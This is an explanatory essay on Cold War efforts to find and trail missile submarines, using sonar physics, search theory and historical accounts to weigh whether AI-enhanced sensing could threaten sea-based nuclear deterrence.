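# Cold War hunting of missile submarines as a precedent for AI threats to nuclear deterrence

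## What does it take to threaten a missile submarine?

A missile submarine (SSBN in naval shorthand) is nuclear-powered and carries ballistic missiles with nuclear warheads. It can stay underwater for months and fire while submerged at targets thousands of miles away. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to find and threaten the other's missile submarines. The work was mostly secret, and the United States relied chiefly on attack submarines (SSNs), which are nuclear-powered and built to hunt ships and other submarines. Analysts now cite that contest when they debate whether AI could make the ocean "transparent", meaning that a state could track submarines reliably enough to destroy them. Some think AI could do this by extracting more from sensor data and combining reports from many sensors. Others cite the Cold War record as evidence that this is unlikely.

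States put nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy knows where missile silos and bomber bases are, but not where a submerged submarine is. A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate, and the prospect of that retaliation deters the attack. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a substantial number of missile submarines must keep operating and be able to receive launch orders through a crisis or a war, and that the adversary must believe they can. Submarines in port contribute little to this because satellites can see them there, so the contest is over the submarines at sea.

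Strategic anti-submarine warfare means finding, tracking and, if ordered, destroying missile submarines, whereas ordinary anti-submarine warfare protects ships. Breemer (1988), in *Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a primer on naval strategy, describes sinking submarines as a bonus in ordinary anti-submarine warfare, where the real aim is to keep them from achieving their purpose. Convoys did this best in both world wars. German submarines had to approach the merchant ships, where escorts were waiting, and the escorts sank more of them than the groups that went out hunting. A missile submarine doesn't have to approach enemy ships. If its missiles have enough range, it can fire from waters near home, so a barrier that confines it there does little good and the hunter has to search for it. Breemer calls open-ocean hunting without advance intelligence a search for a "needle in the haystack".

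The standard of success is higher too. An escort commander wins by sinking a third of the attacking submarines and driving off the rest, but a state that destroys two thirds of an enemy's missile submarines may still lose its cities to the remainder, each of which carries a dozen or more missiles. The attempt itself may also push the other side to "use-them-instead-of-lose-them", a phrase that Breemer reports.

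### The steps of the hunt

A hunt starts with search, which means moving a sensor of limited range through a large area until the target happens to come within reach. Detection is the judgement, from noisy data, that something is there. Localisation determines where it is, and identification determines whether it is a missile submarine. Tracking keeps the position up to date. The closest form of tracking is trailing, in which an attack submarine follows the target continuously, usually in secret and from behind. The hunter can attack with any confidence only after these steps.

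Each step depends on the one before it, so a failure at any step sends the hunter back to an earlier one. A listening submarine may detect a sound but learn only its direction and, at best, its rough distance. It may locate an object and still misidentify it. In shallow water, the high-frequency detail that distinguishes one vessel from another fades with distance, and Stefanick notes that a looped recording of a real submarine would make an adequate decoy. Position information also goes out of date quickly. If the hunter loses contact for six hours with a submarine moving at 10 km per hour, the submarine could be anywhere within 60 km of its last known position, an area of more than 11,000 square km.

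### Sound against noise

Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves do, so navies search for submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar emits no sound and picks up the noise of a submarine's propellers, engines and pumps. DOSITS's *How is sound used to find submarines?* explains that each type of submarine has its own acoustic "signature", which helps with identification. Active sonar emits a pulse and picks up the echo. It can find objects too quiet for passive sonar, the U.S. Navy says, but the pulse gives away the searcher's position.

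What matters in both cases is how far the signal stands above the background noise. For passive sonar, DOSITS's *SONAR Equation* gives the signal-to-noise ratio as

SNR = SL − TL − (NL − AG)

where SL is the source level (how loud the submarine is), TL the transmission loss (how much the sound weakens on its way), NL the noise level at the receiver, and AG the array gain (how much of that noise the receiver can reject). All terms are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 decibels means a factor of ten in intensity. For active sonar the equation becomes

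SNR = SL − 2TL + TS − (NL − AG)

Here SL is the loudness of the searcher's pulse, and TS, the target strength, measures how much of it the hull reflects. The transmission loss counts twice because the sound travels to the submarine and back. The pulse has made only one trip when it reaches the submarine, so it is far stronger there than the echo that returns to the searcher. A missile submarine can therefore usually detect an active sonar well before the sonar detects it, and steer away.

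The hunter cannot control several of these terms. Submarine designers have spent decades lowering the source level. Transmission loss and noise depend on the ocean and vary widely. Stefanick cites measurements off Hainan, in southern China, in which the loss changed by 20 to 30 decibels with small changes in direction, and others from the deep South China Sea in which the noise varied by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

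The hunter can, however, build a bigger receiver. An array is a set of hydrophones (underwater microphones) at known positions, such as in a line on the seabed or on a cable behind a ship. Sound from a distant source reaches each hydrophone at a slightly different moment. DOSITS's *Hydrophone Arrays* describes how those differences reveal the direction of the source, which lets the array filter out noise from other directions and pick up sounds that a single hydrophone would miss. SOSUS, the US network of listening arrays on the seabed, worked this way.

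Listening for longer helps too, because a steady signal accumulates while random noise tends to average out. Forrest (1987), in *Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, teaching material from the US Naval Postgraduate School, puts a number on the gain. For a faint, noise-like signal, detectability depends on an index

d = t × B × (S/N)²

where t is the listening time, B the bandwidth of the receiver, and S/N the plain ratio of signal power to noise power. Because the ratio is squared, quieting is expensive for the listener. If a submarine's radiated sound falls to a tenth, the same array must listen a hundred times as long to detect it equally well. By then the submarine has moved. The ocean also scrambles sound over time and distance, which limits what either longer listening or a longer array can gain, and long arrays need long vessels to carry them or careful manoeuvring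 to tow them.

A detector reports a contact when incoming sound crosses a threshold, and noise alone sometimes crosses it. Lowering the threshold makes the detector more sensitive, so it catches more submarines but also raises more false alarms. In Forrest's model, a threshold that catches a signal with an index of 9 half the time gives a false alarm in about one of every 740 trials on noise alone. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the signal 84% of the time raises the false alarm rate to one in 44. According to Stefanick, searching a large ocean area can involve millions of such decisions an hour. At one million, that change would increase false alarms from about 1,350 an hour to nearly 23,000. No navy could investigate even the smaller number, so in practice the threshold has to be higher still, and the detector misses faint submarines. A tracking system can also combine several false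 alarms into a plausible course for a submarine that does not exist.

### The arithmetic of search

The mathematics of looking for submarines dates from the Second World War. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces search theory to a US Navy research group that wanted an efficient way to detect hostile ones. Its simplest result concerns a search in which the hunter's path, relative to the target, is effectively random:

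P = 1 − e^(−Wvt/A)

P is the probability that the searcher has detected the target after searching for time t. W is the sweep width, the width of the strip the sensor effectively covers as it moves (twice the detection range, for a sensor that never misses within that range). v is the searcher's speed, A is the search area, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* derives the formula by dividing the searcher's path into n short pieces scattered at random over the search area A. In time t the searcher travels a distance vt and sweeps an area Wvt, so each piece has a chance of Wvt/(nA) of passing over the target. The chance that every piece misses is (1 − Wvt/(nA))^n, which approaches e^(−Wvt/A) as n grows. The chance that at least one piece passes over the target is therefore 1 − e^(−Wvt/A).

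Searching in parallel strips, like mowing a lawn, works better than searching at random if the target stays still. Once a hunter with a perfect sensor has swept an area equal to the whole search area, the strip search is certain to have found the target. A random search has only a 63% chance of having found it by then, because it covers some patches more than once and misses others. When the submarine moves, a strip search performs more like a random one, because the submarine can wander into water the hunter has already covered, even if its crew doesn't know anyone is looking.

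Stefanick applies this to a campaign against either Russia or China. Five missile submarines are at sea, each in its own area of 600,000 square km, whose boundaries the United States knows. It sends ten attack submarines, two to each area. Each moves at 10 km per hour to stay quiet and detects anything within 10 km on either side, a sweep width of 20 km. A pair therefore sweeps 400 square km an hour and needs 1,500 hours, about 63 days, to cover its area once. If the missile submarines stayed still, the attack submarines would have found all five by then.

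If they move at even a few kilometres an hour, a 95% chance of finding any given one takes about 180 days. The chance of finding all five in that time is 77% (0.95 to the fifth power), which leaves nearly a one-in-four chance that at least one has not been found. After 60 days, each submarine has a 62% chance of having been found, but the chance that the hunters have found all five is about 10%, and the chance that they have found only one or two is 28%. By the same formula, a 95% chance of finding all five would take more than nine months. Tripling the force to 30 would cut the 180-day search to about two months, but the US Navy had only 50 attack submarines in service at the end of fiscal year 2022 for all its tasks worldwide.

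These figures are optimistic for the hunter because they leave out missed detections within the sensor's range and time spent on false alarms. If each attack submarine met one false contact for every ten hours of searching and needed ten hours to rule it out, the campaign would take twice as long. The 10 km range is also generous against a slow target, and missile submarines on patrol have good reason to go slowly. Chinese estimates from 2021 by Jingyi Wang and colleagues, which Stefanick reproduces, gave a US ship-towed array a range of 1 to 6 km against a slow submarine in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, and 3 to 49 km against a fast one. Cutting the range to 5 km would lengthen the campaign from 180 days to about a year.

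The example also assumes that no one defends the missile submarines. Russia and China keep theirs in bastions, sea areas near home that their other forces protect. An attack submarine crossing a bastion encounters the defenders' sensors at random, just as it encounters its target. If those sensors' combined sweep rate for the attack submarine is three times its own sweep rate for its target, the defenders make the first detection three times out of four.

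The 180-day estimate does make one assumption that works against the hunter, which is that nobody has any idea where each submarine is within its area. Outside information that narrowed each area to a tenth of its size, and stayed current, would cut the search to less than three weeks. But few navies could expect such information in the open Atlantic and Pacific, where US missile submarines patrol an area about ten times larger than either bastion and a search would take about ten times longer.

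### All of them at once

The 77% is the chance that the attacker will have found every submarine at some point in half a year. But a disarming strike, one that leaves the enemy nothing to retaliate with, requires knowing where all the missile submarines are at the same moment. Sinking them one by one as they turn up would warn the other side after the first loss or two, so the attacker has to trail each submarine it finds while searching for the others. In Stefanick's example, the first find comes after about 12 days on average and the last after about 143. The attacker would have to hold the first trail for more than four months, long enough for that submarine to have gone home and another to have taken its place.

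Trailing submarines also sometimes lose their targets. If a navy can trail each of five submarines 90% of the time, and it loses contact with each independently, it trails all five at once only 59% of the time. Trailing by passive sonar is difficult because the sonar gives the target's direction but hardly any information about its distance. To work out the distance, the trailing submarine has to manoeuvre, which takes speed and therefore makes noise. Stefanick concludes that secret trailing over long periods is reliable only when the hunter has an acoustic advantage (it can hear the other submarine before being heard) and can move at least as fast as its target without giving itself away, as American attack submarines could against many Soviet submarines.

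The hunter's best option is therefore to follow each missile submarine from port rather than search for it at sea. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer whom Stefanick quotes, told Congress in 2018 that the navy must follow every departing Chinese missile submarine closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch, because no one could count on finding them once a crisis had begun. This requires at least one attack submarine for every missile submarine at sea, starting in peacetime and continuing indefinitely. The hunter must also wait where the other side knows to look. A navy can fill the approaches to its own ports with sensors and patrols and check behind each departing submarine for a follower, a practice that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

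## Did either superpower hold the other's missile submarines at risk?

The United States held Soviet missile submarines at risk for a time, but the Soviet Union probably never did the same to American ones. From about 1970, American attack submarines secretly trailed Soviet missile submarines, sometimes for an entire patrol. A disarming strike would have required trailing all of them at once, and it is much less clear that the Americans ever did that. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2003) is the main unclassified account of the American effort.

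### Listening across an ocean

The first SOSUS test array went into the water off the Bahamas in 1951, and by 1958 arrays covered both American coasts and Hawaii. Each array had 40 hydrophones along 1,000 feet of cable, at the depth of the deep sound channel, a layer of water that traps sound and carries it very long distances.

Early trials picked up surface ships at about 100 miles. Narrow-band analysis later extended the range, in good conditions, to a whole ocean basin. A submarine's pumps, generators and gears hum at fixed frequencies, while the background noise of the sea is spread across all frequencies. A narrow filter tuned to one of the submarine's tones lets that tone through and blocks most of the noise. If noise is even across a band 100 hertz wide, a filter one hertz wide admits only a hundredth of it, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio for the tone by 20 decibels. Nuclear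 submarines were especially exposed because their reactor coolant pumps ran all the time, whereas a diesel-electric submarine could switch to its battery and go quiet.

In 1961, arrays on the US East Coast tracked the *George Washington*, the first American missile submarine, all the way to the United Kingdom. In July 1962, an array off Barbados detected, from thousands of miles away, a Soviet nuclear submarine passing through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

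SOSUS could not pinpoint submarines by itself. It could only indicate an area to search, often a very large one, and many of the contacts that aircraft and submarines investigated were merchant ships or marine animals. Its coverage was also incomplete. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, five Soviet submarines sailed from the Arctic to the Caribbean, and the US Navy did not detect them until they met the American ships enforcing the quarantine. The navy responded by placing arrays farther forward, at the straits and gaps that Soviet submarines had to use. SOSUS had 22 installations by 1974, and unclassified descriptions from 1981 put the number at 36. Long-range aircraft followed up contacts by dropping sonobuoys, which are floating hydrophones that transmit the sounds they pick up by radio.

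The other half of the system was a quiet attack submarine. In the Thresher class, which entered service in the early 1960s, designers mounted the engines and other machinery on a flexible raft inside the hull so that less vibration reached the water. In return, the navy accepted a larger, more expensive and slightly slower submarine. The Sturgeon class of 37 submarines followed from 1967. Its sonar had a wider field of view, and Cote credits it with making secret trailing routine. The trailing submarine stayed behind its target, where the target's sonar was least effective, and close enough that a mistake could reveal it.

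Attack submarines also recorded Soviet submarines at sea, building up a library of sound signatures that went down to individual boats. Computers of the period could examine only a limited number of frequencies, so operators needed to know in advance which ones to check. The library also included how loud each class was. Planners used this to work out how far away they could expect to hear it, and therefore how many aircraft and submarines a barrier needed.

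### The Yankee patrols

The Soviet navy began deploying the Yankee class (a NATO code name, like the other Soviet class names here) in 1968. Its missiles could not reach the United States from Soviet waters, so each submarine had to cross at least one Western barrier to get within range. An American attack submarine could therefore wait near a gap until SOSUS reported an approaching Yankee, then intercept and follow it, rather than search hundreds of thousands of square kilometres at random. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and the patrol aircraft could often find the Yankee again and direct the attack submarine back to it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American commanders became confident in about 1970 that they could track these patrols.

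Few documents from the trails are public. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the navy released two heavily censored reports in 2000. One describes how USS *Batfish* followed a Yankee in the Atlantic during a mission from 2 March to 17 May 1978. The other concerns an Echo II in the Pacific in 1972. The Echo II carried cruise missiles, so it was not a missile submarine in the sense used here.

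Cote infers that both sides expected any Soviet missile submarine still behind the barriers when a war began to be lost, in port or on the way, before it could fire at the United States. American attack submarines and aircraft were there to quickly sink those already on patrol. This approach was weakest before a war, when the Americans could use the barriers to detect submarines but not to stop them. In a crisis, the Soviets could have sent more submarines through than the Americans were ready to trail.

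Even so, the Yankee patrols are hard to reconcile with the expert opinion of the time. SIPRI (1974), the Stockholm peace research institute, described missile submarines as "virtually immune" to a concerted attack because they had millions of cubic miles of ocean to hide in. The Yankees operated in the same ocean, but they were loud and had to enter it through a few known gaps.

### The move to the bastions

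The Delta class, deployed from 1973, carried missiles with ranges of 3,500 to nearly 5,000 miles. A Delta could hit the United States from the Barents Sea or from under the Arctic ice, so it no longer had to cross a SOSUS barrier. The rest of the Soviet navy could protect it in a bastion near home.

American intelligence took years to accept that this protection had become the Soviet navy's main wartime job. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes American admirals who assumed that the Soviet navy would fight as their own would, by contesting the Atlantic sea lanes. US intelligence agencies did not formally agree until November 1981 that attacks on shipping were a secondary Soviet mission. *Red Perimeter Defeated* (Haas, 2020) argues that the comparison with the earlier battles of the Atlantic fits only part of the Cold War,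 and the Soviet use of bastions supports that argument.

The US Navy decided to send its attack submarines in after the Deltas. In peacetime it had enough of them, in principle, to assign at least one to each Soviet missile submarine at sea. By Cote's figures, the Soviet Union had about 65 missile submarines in the 1980s and kept 80 to 90% of them in port, which leaves roughly 7 to 13 at sea. The United States was building towards 100 attack submarines and kept about a fifth of them deployed forward.

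To find the submarines, the navy now depended on a worldwide network of centres, run from 1972, that combined intercepted radio and radar signals, underwater sound, satellite images and ship reports. Ford and Rosenberg explain that satellite images could show a missile submarine leaving port and returning, while seabed arrays and ships towing long lines of hydrophones supplied most of the information in between.

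The strongest claim for this system comes from Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the late 1980s. In a 2000 interview that Ford and Rosenberg print, he recalled that his intelligence officer could identify individual Soviet submarines, so that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". If they were at sea, he had an attack submarine on them, and he felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarine force at very short notice. Taken literally, he was claiming to know where every Soviet missile submarine in one ocean was at the same moment. But he was speaking more than a decade later, about peacetime, and about a force that was mostly in port. The words "on them" are also in square brackets in the printed text, which marks them as an addition to what he said.

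Tracking Soviet missile submarines would have been harder in wartime. Those in port would have put to sea, and the Americans would have had to either reach the Soviet coast in time to catch them coming out or search the bastions for them. The water there was too shallow for the Americans to use the deep sound channel. Cote notes that almost all outside analysts were pessimistic about the Americans' chances, but he thinks they may have been too pessimistic, because the smooth floor of the Barents Sea reflects sound well and submariners who served there describe excellent listening conditions.

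Firing was dangerous for the attacker too. In Cote's illustration, a torpedo launched from ten miles away takes about ten minutes to arrive, and the target hears it almost immediately. For the first eight minutes, the attacker must move slowly and keep pointing at the target to steer the torpedo by wire. Meanwhile, the target or an unnoticed escort can fire back along the same line.

### Soviet quieting

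American planners had expected quiet Soviet submarines since the early 1960s, and for almost twenty years they were wrong. Navy specialists had firmly predicted that the Delta would be quiet, and a senior navy official later told Congress that they lost much of their credibility when it turned out to be loud. The navy then made the opposite mistake with the Victor III, an attack submarine first deployed in 1978, which was quieter than it had estimated.

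The Akula, which followed in the mid-1980s, was roughly as quiet as the Sturgeons and the early boats of the newer Los Angeles class. Its tones no longer stood out from the rest of its noise, so narrow-band analysis was of little use. Cote attributes the improvement to rafted machinery, which the Americans had used since the Thresher, and to milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba that let Soviet yards make quieter propellers. One participant recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find and hold a single Akula. Admiral Kinnard McKee, the head of the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, told Congress in 1986 that eventually "nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything".

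Victor IIIs and Akulas were attack submarines, however. The Delta missile submarines remained louder than the Akula and much louder than the newest American boats, so the United States kept its acoustic lead over Soviet missile submarines for longer than its lead over the best Soviet attack submarines. Jeremiah's memory of the late 1980s can therefore be broadly right even though Cote dates the start of acoustic parity to about 1980.

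### What the Walker ring contributed

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, and the people he recruited sold naval secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985. Cote says that their information showed the Soviet navy how vulnerable its missile submarines were. In his view, this explains why Soviet exercises shifted from the mid-1970s away from distant waters and towards protecting missile submarines, a change that had puzzled American analysts. His evidence is a remark at a 1999 symposium by Richard Haver, who had led the US Navy's analysis of its most sensitive intelligence on Soviet war plans. Haver was well placed to know, but his remark is weaker evidence than a Soviet document would be.

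Other evidence suggests that the Soviets would have adopted the bastions anyway. The Delta's missiles allowed it to patrol near home, and the first Deltas were at sea by 1973. The American intention was also not much of a secret. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets. An interviewee in CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series* believes that the Soviets knew exactly what the US Navy would do, but says only that they "probably" had good intelligence from Walker. Moscow most likely learned from the Walker ring how well the trailing worked, which public statements could not have revealed. Cote does not credit the ring with the quieting of Soviet submarines.

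### The Soviet hunt

According to Ford and Rosenberg, the Soviet navy's most critical defensive task was to sink American missile submarines before they could launch. The navy tried several ways of finding them.

One way for the Soviet Union to threaten American missile submarines was to trail them from port. In the summer of 1983, Soviet attack submarines operated near the American missile submarine bases at Kings Bay, Georgia, and Puget Sound, Washington. Trailing works only if the follower is quiet enough to escape notice. The first Soviet nuclear submarines had two reactors, two fast-turning propellers and a double hull that was noisy at speed, and the next generation was still loud. An American crew could expect to hear such a submarine before it heard them. The CIA judged in 1972 that the Soviets probably considered trailing Western missile submarines unworkable.

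Another was ocean surveillance. The Soviet Union had some seabed hydrophones, radio intercept stations on land, intelligence-gathering ships, reconnaissance aircraft, and satellites that carried radar or listened for electronic emissions. Much of this worked better against surface ships than against a submerged submarine that kept radio silence. The hydrophone network was limited and hard to expand because the Soviet Union had no comparable set of allies with coasts on the open Atlantic and Pacific. SOSUS had facilities in Norway, Iceland, Britain, Japan and many other places along the routes that Soviet submarines took.

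Soviet researchers also looked for traces other than sound. A moving submarine leaves a wake of disturbed water, which may differ slightly in temperature or chemistry from the water around it, and it can disturb the surface above. Making the submarine quieter would not hide it from a sensor that followed this trail. But waves, currents and marine life also disturb the water, and the trail fades. American intelligence took Soviet research on both acoustic and non-acoustic detection seriously enough to monitor it throughout the period.

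The 1982 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, judged that the Soviet navy could not detect American missile submarines in the open ocean, or keep contact with one it found by chance. The new Trident missile then made the submarines harder to find, because its longer range let them reach their targets from far more of the ocean.

### Why American submarines stayed hidden

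The *George Washington*'s crossing in 1961 showed that an American missile submarine could be as easy to follow as a Soviet one, but the US Navy learned this from its own arrays. The Navy's designers tried to build submarines that SOSUS could not detect, while the engineers behind SOSUS kept improving it. Through this contest, the Navy discovered a tone made by the *Thresher*'s turning propeller blades during its early trials. Later, SOSUS often picked up unwanted tones from American submarines at sea, some from worn machinery.

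Such faults were slow to fix. When USS *Gurnard*, a Sturgeon-class boat, proved surprisingly noisy, investigators traced the noise to many small defects in its parts rather than to its design. Contractors had supplied the defective parts and the shipyard had not checked them well enough, so the navy had to impose strict and expensive quality control on both.

Robert Morse, the navy's assistant secretary for research, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in the technology and that the Soviets could take the same steps. Cote argues that they took so long because they were less aware than the Americans of how a hunter would find their submarines. The Soviet navy also had less power over its shipyards, which belonged to separate ministries. The United States checked its own submarines for weaknesses through a standing program, the SSBN Security Program. Rozmus, one of its founding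 members, traces it to Cold War concern about the vulnerability of nuclear weapon systems.

### Two readings of the record

Some scholars take the American success as proof that a determined state can find second-strike forces. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that analysts have badly underrated American intelligence against submarines and mobile land-based missiles, during and after the Cold War, and have therefore underrated how vulnerable second-strike forces are. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, use the same history to argue that such forces are not inherently safe.

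Cote puts more weight on the conditions that favored the Americans, who had friendly coasts beside the gaps, deep water that carried sound, and an opponent that neglected to make its submarines quieter for two decades. He describes the American lead in quieting as fleeting because it rested on persistent attention to engineering detail, which the Soviets could copy.

The evidence on the Yankees favors Long and Green, because the Soviet Union spent heavily on a second-strike force and the United States regularly followed parts of it. But American missile submarines used the same oceans in the same years, and the Soviet Union could not find them. So the record does not support a general rule that missile submarines are vulnerable, or SIPRI's rule that they are immune. "Vulnerable" can also mean anything from a few submarines being followed to an enemy being able to destroy the whole force in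 one blow. There is good evidence that the United States followed some Yankees, but Jeremiah's recollection is almost the only evidence that it could have destroyed them all at once.

The public record cannot settle the point, though more declassification might. Both main accounts had navy backing. A vice admiral sponsored Cote's project, and Ford and Rosenberg abridged their article from an official study for the Directors of Naval Intelligence. Most of that study's interview records remain classified. The two released trailing reports describe successful trails but omit how many patrols went unfollowed, how often the Americans lost contact, and how many submarines they were following on any given day.

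Soviet fear of American submarine hunting does not prove how effective it was. At least three times in the 1980s, the United States sent its entire attack submarine force to sea within days, partly to impress Moscow, so the Soviet navy may have been guarding against a threat that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated.

There is even less evidence about Soviet efforts to trail American missile submarines. For *Cold War Anti-Submarine Warfare*, Friedman could draw on what Russians published during a brief period of openness. But the claim that the Soviets did not follow these submarines still rests largely on American estimates, which could not include any trailing that the crews never noticed.

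## Did the hunt make nuclear war more likely?

Peacetime trailing never led to a nuclear exchange. Critics worried more about what American submarines would do in a crisis or a conventional war. The Delta class made this urgent because it could fire at the United States from its bastions. Washington could leave the Deltas alone there, as Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the US Navy from 1970 to 1974, preferred, or it could send attack submarines in after them. In January 1986, Admiral James Watkins, who held the same post from 1982 to 1986, publicly chose to send them in, as part of the Maritime Strategy, the navy's plan for a worldwide conventional war with the Soviet Union. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) quotes his intention to "wage an aggressive campaign against all Soviet submarines, including ballistic missile submarines", using conventional weapons.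 Retired Rear Admiral Mike McDevitt recalls, in CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*, that many of the strategy's ideas entered official war plans and that the fleet practised them in major exercises.

### What the navy hoped to gain

Watkins wanted to shift the nuclear balance while the war was still conventional, so that Moscow would see less to gain from escalating and would agree to stop. *Strategic ASW And The Conventional Defense Of Europe* (Dismukes, 1987) gives the fullest account of how this might work. Dismukes, who ran a research group that advised navy planners, believed the Soviet Union meant to hold its missile submarines back from the first nuclear strikes. Even if American missiles and bombers destroyed the Soviet land-based forces, the submarines would still threaten American cities and so protect Soviet ones. Losing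 this reserve would make any nuclear war far more dangerous for Moscow. NATO expected to lose a conventional war in Europe, and would then have to choose between defeat and using nuclear weapons first. Sinking missile submarines offered another way to put pressure on Moscow, provided that the West asked only for a ceasefire and a return to the pre-war borders.

The navy also wanted to force Soviet attack submarines to guard the bastions, which would keep them away from the ships carrying troops and supplies to Europe. Admiral McKee told Congress in 1984 that "a handful of submarines" could tie up Soviet forces out of all proportion to their number, because Soviet planners would not know what they would do. The Americans had to make Moscow fear for its missile submarines, but did not have to sink many of them. Even shifting the nuclear balance required only steady losses, not a disarming strike.

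In *The Return of Great-Power Competition*, Dismukes (2020) finds the argument about shipping illogical. Soviet submarines did not train to attack defended convoys, and the Soviet navy never held a large exercise to practice attacking Atlantic shipping. Watkins also could not force the Soviet navy to guard the bastions, because it had already been doing so for more than a dozen years.

### Whether the plan could work

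Stefanick examined the plan in a 1987 book, *Strategic Antisubmarine Warfare and Naval Strategy*, and first published its main argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Attacking the Soviet Sea Based Deterrent* (1986). He thought the Soviet Union could send well over half of its 62 missile submarines to sea within a few days of a warning, while American submarines from the East Coast needed at least five days to reach Soviet Arctic waters. After setting some submarines aside to escort aircraft carriers and guard the gaps farther south, the United States might send 20 to 30, which would also tie up a large part of its own force.

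Stefanick then calculated how long 20 submarines would need to search the shallow Soviet Arctic shelf, an area of 800,000 square nautical miles, for the newest Soviet missile submarines. At 20 knots, they would have a 95% chance of detecting their targets after about nine weeks if their sonar reached 2 nautical miles, or after about two days if it reached 50. Both ranges were realistic because noise under the ice can change by a factor of a thousand within a day. He expected a real search to take about a month. But submarines usually search at less than 10 knots, and halving the speed doubles all of these times.

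The estimate also left out Soviet countermeasures. The Soviet navy could scatter decoys that sounded like missile submarines and lay mines around them, and the Americans would have to investigate each one. Stefanick doubted that the plan would still be feasible by the late 1990s, when more of the Soviet fleet would be quiet. His figures are strong evidence that a quick disarming strike was not feasible, but weaker evidence against Watkins's plan, which did not need one.

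### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that the pressures of a major conventional war could drive leaders to decisions they neither intended nor wanted. As Dismukes summarizes the argument, Moscow might mistake a campaign against its missile submarines for the start of a surprise attack on its land-based missiles and bombers, and strike first. Accidentally sinking missile submarines while hunting attack submarines could have a similar effect.

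Desmond Ball, an Australian specialist in nuclear strategy, set out the dangers in "Nuclear War at Sea" (1985–86) and applied them to the North Pacific in *Provocative Plans* (1991). The first was the pressure to fire missiles before losing them. In 1989 the Soviet Pacific Fleet based 26 missile submarines at Petropavlovsk, on the Kamchatka peninsula, but usually only three or four were on patrol. Another 15 to 25% waited at the dock, ready to fire from there, but they needed 10 to 12 hours to start their reactors and at least as long again to reach the Sea of Okhotsk, their bastion. The Americans therefore had good reason to strike before the submarines in port escaped, and navy aircraft practised attacks on the port. John Lehman, the Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that American submarines would attack missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war". Soviet leaders would have to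 choose between losing the missiles and firing them. If they fired, Ball thought, they would most likely launch their land-based missiles too.

The need for speed made a crisis more dangerous as well. Watkins hoped to send the attack submarines forward 10 to 30 days before a war began. Ball pointed out that Soviet leaders would probably not have decided on war by then, and might decide on it only after seeing the American submarines leave. A participant in the debate whom CIMSEC interviewed had feared that rushing attack submarines into the Barents Sea during a crisis would cause "an entirely unnecessary war". Recalling the submarines would be hard too. Stefanick noted that Moscow might not believe a promise to withdraw submarines it could not see.

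Even a president who wanted to spare Soviet missile submarines might not have been able to. Vice Admiral Robert Kaufman said in 1977 that all enemy submarines would be "fair game" in a conventional war. Perse also quotes Admiral Lee Baggett, the navy's director of naval warfare, who told Congress in 1985 that crews could not reliably tell missile submarines from attack submarines in combat, and that the problem would get worse. An American captain defending a convoy route could therefore have destroyed part of the Soviet deterrent without knowing it.

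Many submarines on both sides also carried nuclear torpedoes, rockets or depth bombs for use against other submarines. Ball imagined that a captain might use a nuclear weapon if he had run out of conventional ones or saw no other way to escape. American army and air force nuclear weapons had electronic locks that only a code from higher authority could open. The navy's nuclear depth bombs and nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles had no such locks, so a crew could physically fire them without a code. The navy relied instead on strict launch procedures and carefully selected personnel.

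Poor communications made the hunt harder to control. An attack submarine might be in contact with its commanders only once every 12 hours, and less often during a fight. If a nuclear weapon exploded underwater, leaders on both sides might not know who had fired it or why. They might also be losing other sources of information. The Soviet network for tracking American ships was an obvious target, but Moscow also relied on it for warning of a nuclear attack.

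### The defenders' answers

Navy leaders replied that events on land would decide whether Moscow used nuclear weapons. Dismukes cites Watkins and Captain Linton Brooks, a navy strategist, for this view, and adds that Soviet leaders would have had no good target if they decided to fire their submarine missiles before losing them. The remaining submarines could not destroy enough American weapons to prevent retaliation. A larger attack on American nuclear forces would use up the Soviet land-based missiles and leave Moscow with no reserve. An attack on American cities would be suicidal, because the United States could retaliate with its own missile submarines.

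He also thought Moscow would have time to think, because losses at sea would build up over tens of days, whereas a missile attack on silos takes minutes. Nuclear depth bombs would be a poor defence inside a bastion, where most of the submarines were Soviet. And he doubted that Soviet leaders would let submarine captains decide for themselves whether to launch.

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, disagreed in "A Strategic Misstep" (1986). He argued that losing missile submarines would put pressure on Moscow to restore the balance by attacking American nuclear forces. He thought Moscow might also use a few nuclear weapons at sea or on land to show how seriously it took the losses.

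Dismukes has the better argument that a deliberate launch against the United States was unlikely, and Stefanick, a critic of the strategy, agreed that it was. But Dismukes assumed that leaders on both sides would be well informed and in control of their forces, which Ball doubted. His estimate of tens of days also applies to submarines at sea, while Ball's figures show that most of the Pacific force was in port, where aircraft could attack it in one raid.

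The more plausible danger was a small nuclear attack at sea. Stefanick pointed out that ordinary torpedoes have trouble following a target in shallow, echoing water, which would make a nuclear depth bomb tempting. The Soviets might use one against an American submarine in the Arctic, far from any city, without regarding it as widening the war. The United States would then have to decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons. A 1982 Pentagon planning document said that a nuclear war that began with Soviet attacks at sea would "not necessarily remain limited to the sea".

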